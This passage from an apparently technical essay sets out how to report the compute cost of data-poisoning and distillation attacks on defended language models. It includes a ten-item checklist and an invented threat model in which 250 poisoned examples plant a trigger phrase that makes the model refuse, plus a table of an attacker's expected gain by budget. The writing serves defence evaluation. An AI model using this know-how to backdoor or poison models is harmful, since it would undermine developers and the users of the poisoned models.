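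Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that a description of an attacker's capabilities should include computational effort, along with knowledge and limits on what the attacker can change. They want threat models to reflect the resources attacks and defenses require in practice, but they don't propose a unit. They also expect outsiders to retest fewer defenses for language models than for image classifiers, because each test takes much more compute. If they are right, readers will depend more on the budgets that defense designers report.

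Some threat models don't need to count compute. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) study attackers who train a copy of a model on its outputs. Their threat model limits the number of queries and the number of different prompts, and describes how the attacker can interact with the model. It doesn't limit computation on the attacker's own machines, because the provider controls only access to the model.

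That choice affects their results. One defense alters a model's outputs to make them poor training material, and its designers had tested it against an attacker who trained on the outputs unedited. Libon and colleagues deleted repetitive passages before training, which took no extra queries, and the copy became significantly more accurate. For a poisoning defense that relies on training runs requiring a lot of compute, treating compute as unlimited would rule out the protection in advance. But the separate limits are worth adopting, because a poisoner's private rehearsals and real attempts also have different limits.

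### Measuring attack success against compute

Howe and colleagues give the fullest example of how to account for both the attacker's and the defender's compute. They studied attacks that add text to a prompt to make a language model misclassify it. Their results do not cover poisoning, but the same method could be applied to it. They tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters and, for each attack, plotted the success rate against the compute spent on a single input.

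They express that compute as a share of the model's pretraining compute, which makes models of different sizes easier to compare. On a spam-detection task, an attack that used 0.0001% of pretraining compute succeeded 50% of the time against Pythia models. After the defender spent 0.001% of pretraining compute on training the model against attacks, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. For the largest Pythia model, those shares come to about 52 seconds of GPU time for the attacker and 9 minutes for the defender, at the speed assumed above.

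A budget stated as a share of pretraining compute can mislead when models were trained on different amounts of data. Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so 1,000 fine-tuning runs on 100 million tokens each would take a third as much compute as pretraining. Howe and colleagues estimate that most of the Qwen2.5 models they used were trained on 10.5 trillion tokens. The same 1,000 runs would take about 1% of pretraining compute for a model of the same size trained on that much data.

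To describe the curves, Howe and colleagues relate the odds of success to compute. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the attacker's compute, a straight line on their plots means that

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^b \kappa^a,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by $10^a$. If $a = 0.5$, an attacker who succeeds 10% of the time would succeed 26% of the time with ten times the compute, and 53% with a hundred times. A defense could reduce $b$, which makes every attack weaker, or reduce $a$, which makes extra compute less useful.

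Nobody has shown that poisoning follows this formula. In one of Muhamed and colleagues' experiments, the success rate of random search leveled off well below 100%, while the formula predicts that it keeps rising. A researcher who fits the curve to budgets of 10 to 100 runs should not use it to predict the success rate at 10,000.

Howe and colleagues also compared how fast each side's compute has to grow. They count the compute the defender uses to train the model and to search for attacks to train it on. At every model size they studied, if the defender doubled this compute, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling their own. But attacks on larger models took relatively more compute, and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending. A single ratio of attacker to defender compute would not have shown either pattern.

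### What to report

A claim about the cost of poisoning a defended model should include ten items:

1. The poison budget, as a number of examples and as a share of the training data.
2. The compute budget in two units, one of them victim-scale runs, and how much of it the attack used.
3. The size of any proxy runs, and how well their results predicted those of full runs.
4. What the attacker knows and which models they start with. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, for example, the attacker knows the clean data, the architecture, the training method and the target. A public model trained in the same way as the victim's could save the attacker a full run.
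5. What feedback the attacker gets from the real victim, such as answers from the deployed model.
6. The number of real attempts, and whether the attacker can change the poisons between them.
7. The deadline, counted from when the attacker learns about the defense.
8. The defender's overhead, including lost accuracy and the runs needed to tune the defense.
9. The attack success rate at several compute budgets, including zero, with the number of random seeds.
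10. Whether each cost comes from a successful attack, a failed search or a guess.

The last item can be stated in a few words. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* gives its strongest attacker the defender's scoring code and lets them choose which labels to change, but not the new labels. The paper therefore calls its result a lower bound on what an attacker who knows the defense could achieve.

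### A complete threat model

Here is how the ten items might look for the 8-billion-parameter model. The defense and all the results are invented. The defense adds 25% to training compute, so a victim-scale run takes $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations and costs $8.33 instead of $6.67.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | The model refuses any request that contains a chosen phrase and otherwise behaves normally. Success is the share of refusals on 500 test prompts that the attacker did not use in the search. |
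| Poison budget | 250 of 200,000 training examples, or 0.125% |
| Compute budget | 1,000 victim-scale runs, or $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations. This is about 4,200 GPU-hours and $8,300 at December 2026 prices ($2 per GPU-hour). The attack used all of it. |
| Proxies | 6,000 runs on a tenth of the data, equal to 600 full runs, followed by 400 full runs. When the researchers compared pairs of poison sets, proxy and full runs agreed on the better one 80% of the time. |
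| Knowledge and starting models | The attacker has the public base model, the clean data, the training code and the defense with its settings, but not the victim's random seed. |
| Feedback | None before the company deploys the model |
| Attempts | One |
| Deadline | 30 days from the announcement of the defense to the end of data collection. The attacker needs at least six GPUs to finish in time. |
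| Defender's overhead | $1.67 per run. The company does 20 full runs, including 19 for tuning, for a total of $33. Accuracy falls by 0.5 percentage points. |
| Attack success rate | 2% with no runs, 5% with 10, 12% with 100 and 31% with 1,000, averaged over three seeds. As a check beyond the budget, 2,000 runs gave 38%. |
| Source of the figures | The success rates come from completed attacks. A second method failed with 200 runs. |
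| Claim | No attacker within these limits succeeds more than 15% of the time with 100 runs, or 35% with 1,000. That no better attack exists is a guess. |

Anyone with about $8,300 can test this claim. The table also shows that the defense offers little protection from a lone professional hacker, who could pay for all 1,000 runs. Without the price, a reader might think 1,000 training runs are a serious obstacle.

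The figure for 2,000 runs follows a recommendation by Carlini and colleagues to double the attacker's effort and see whether success rises. Success rose from 31% to 38%, so the attack had not reached its limit at 1,000 runs. The defender can say how well this attack does on $8,300, but not how well the defense holds up against an attacker with a much larger budget.

### Mistakes that distort the cost

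Suppose the company had tried only the second method, which failed after 200 runs costing $1,700. It might have reported that breaking the defense costs more than $1,700, even though the first method succeeds 12% of the time for half that price. The second method's failure shows only that one search did not work with one budget, possibly because of a bug. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing any new attack on models known to be vulnerable, so anyone who reports a failed search should also report how well the same search works with the defense switched off.

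Another mistake is to leave out tuning runs. If the researchers tried eight versions of their search and spent 1,000 runs on each, developing the attack cost about $67,000. A paper should give both that figure and the $8,300 it costs to repeat the attack with the published settings. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report all of an attack's settings and how they chose them, which would let readers check the larger figure. Leaving out the defender's 19 tuning runs would also understate the cost of the defense, by a factor of 20.

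Comparisons between methods also need equal compute budgets. Muhamed and colleagues' strongest method for estimating each poison's influence separately succeeded 40% of the time on average with 10 trials and 56% with 1,500. Comparing the 10-trial result with another method's 1,500-trial result would overstate the second method's advantage, because part of it would come from extra compute.

Giving one budget instead of a curve can hide the attack that makes the most sense for the attacker. In the invented example, the attacker's average gain (the chance of success times its value $V$, minus the cost) comes to:

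| Runs | Cost | Success rate | Average gain if $V$ = $20,000 | Average gain if $V$ = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 2% | $400 | $2,000 |
| 10 | $83 | 5% | $917 | $4,917 |
| 100 | $833 | 12% | $1,567 | $11,167 |
| 1,000 | $8,333 | 31% | –$2,133 | $22,667 |
| 2,000 | $16,667 | 38% | –$9,067 | $21,333 |

An attacker seeking a $20,000 prize would lose money on 1,000 runs but can expect to gain $1,567 with 100. If the company reported only the 1,000-run result, it might wrongly conclude that nobody would attack for that prize. For a $100,000 prize, an attacker does best with 1,000 runs, even if they could afford 2,000.
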